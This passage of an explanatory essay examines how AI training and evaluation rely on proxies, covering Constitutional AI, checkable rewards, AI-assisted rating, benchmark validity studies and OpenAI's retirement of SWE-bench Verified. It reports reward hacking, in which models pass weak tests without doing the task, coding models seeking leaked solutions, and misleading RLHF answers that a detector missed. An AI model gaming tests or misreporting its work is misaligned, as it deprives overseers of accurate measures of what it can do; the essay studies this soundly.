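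In Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic, a language model compares answers using written principles, and its choices replace some of the human ones. Outsiders can read and dispute these principles, which they can't do with the habits of 40 contractors. The label is still a proxy, because it records how one model applies the principles.

### Checkable rewards

Developers can also avoid raters by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. These checks don't reward flattery. They are nearly perfect for formal proofs, provided that the formal statement expresses what people wanted to prove. Tests of ordinary software cover only some of what a program should do, so a model can get a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) calls this reward hacking and lists reports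 of it by outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR's reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Newer models still look for existing answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models unfamiliar problems in an environment with every route to an existing solution removed. Nearly all of them searched for one anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, though some did so much more often and persistently than others. Gui thinks the models learned this during training in environments where answers did leak. That would explain why they search even when there is nothing to find, but Gui observed only the finished models, not their training.

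Checkable rewards no longer depend on raters who can't tell whether an answer is correct, but they rely more on tests that don't cover everything. They also help little with requests for advice or comfort, for which no test exists.

### AI assistance for raters

A third reply is to give human judges an AI assistant that looks for faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a trial in which people and AI agents checked the 731 programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro for errors. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these by running tests and reading code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the AI analysis.

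The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74 per cent of cases. The agents were weakest at spotting tests that let incomplete work pass, the fault that reward hacking exploits. They found it in 4.1 per cent of all tasks, while the engineers found it in 9.4 per cent.

So the assistance made a large audit practical but was too lenient. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the comparison provides little evidence about what it missed. The trial also provides no evidence about judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound, which differs from judging a programming task.

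To avoid relying on the rater's judgement, Wen and colleagues trained a detector on a model's internal activity. The detector had recognised deliberately planted faults in programs almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that arose from ordinary RLHF.

### Benchmarks as a measure of competence

Developers, customers and governments also want to know how competent a model is in general. The data do not record competence directly either, so these groups rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a method of scoring. Anyone who uses a benchmark to measure "reasoning" assumes that its tasks require reasoning and little else, and that models which do well on them will reason well elsewhere.

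For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review excludes benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and these may be better or worse.

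A benchmark built from a convenient source inherits that source's assumptions. If its questions come from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, for example, the examiners will have chosen easy numbers, and the results may not hold for harder ones. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics. It is weaker evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading and arithmetic. Models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals.

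*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested validity statistically. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with technical problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Measures of the same quality should agree better than measures of different qualities, as in the comparison suggested for diabetes and kidney disease.

Benchmarks for "reasoning" agreed with benchmarks for "knowledge" about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks. Benchmarks for safety qualities such as bias often agreed weakly even when they were meant to measure the same thing. In one analysis, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

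BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how this can happen. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that a BBQ score is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

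Agreement between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks does not prove that they measure badly. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size goes with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Larger and newer models may likewise know more and reason better, in which case two sound benchmarks would rank them alike. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. Low agreement between safety benchmarks does not prove bad measurement either, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

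### Experiments with substitutes

Researchers also use benchmark scores as outcomes when they study how to build better models. To test whether more mathematical text in training improves reasoning, they would ideally train the same large model with and without the extra text and compare the results. Few can afford this, so they replace part of the experiment with something cheaper. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) sorts the resulting risks by four kinds of validity: statistical (whether the estimate is reliable), internal (whether the change caused the effect), external (whether the effect carries over to the intended model) and construct (whether the experiment varied and measured the right things).

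Using a smaller model as a substitute for a larger one mainly threatens external validity. One team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but such predictions have failed when the mix of training data changed.

Replacing the treatment or the outcome with a proxy threatens a study's construct validity. Researchers who study whether models leak private data often train a finished model on that data repeatedly. The data would have appeared only once in the original training, so these researchers tend to overestimate the leak. Others estimate a benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark. This shortcut has failed for the best models, where accurate estimates matter most.

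Comparing existing models takes even fewer resources. Newer designs do better on benchmarks, but over the same years developers have also made training data more similar to benchmark tasks, so improvements attributed to the design may come from the data. König and colleagues show where such errors can enter but do not estimate how large they usually are.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

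SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software and checks the fixes with hidden tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024, keeping 500 of the 1,699 problems that software engineers had reviewed from an older benchmark. It became a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

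Engineers examined the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the hardest problems and amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500, or about 16 per cent. If a model can't solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score it can fairly reach is around 84 per cent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and this slowdown may have had more to do with the tests than with the models.

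OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and all of them had memorized some problems well enough to reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description. Flawed tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, but the two errors don't cancel. A model that has memorized a solution can also produce what the flawed test requires, which gives it an advantage over a model that programs better but hasn't memorized the solution. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

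OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after the audit by agents and engineers led it to estimate that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, the broken tasks that models passed must have made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Models could pass them by meeting requirements that nobody had stated or by submitting incomplete work that weak tests accepted. The final score therefore can't be taken at face value, though much of the rise is surely real, since broken tasks alone could not account for 57 percentage points.

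OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks. It had earlier pointed to GDPVal, where professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the whole answer. Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data, and a reviewer can accept a correct solution that a rigid test would reject. The score then depends again on whether the reviewers can recognise a good answer.
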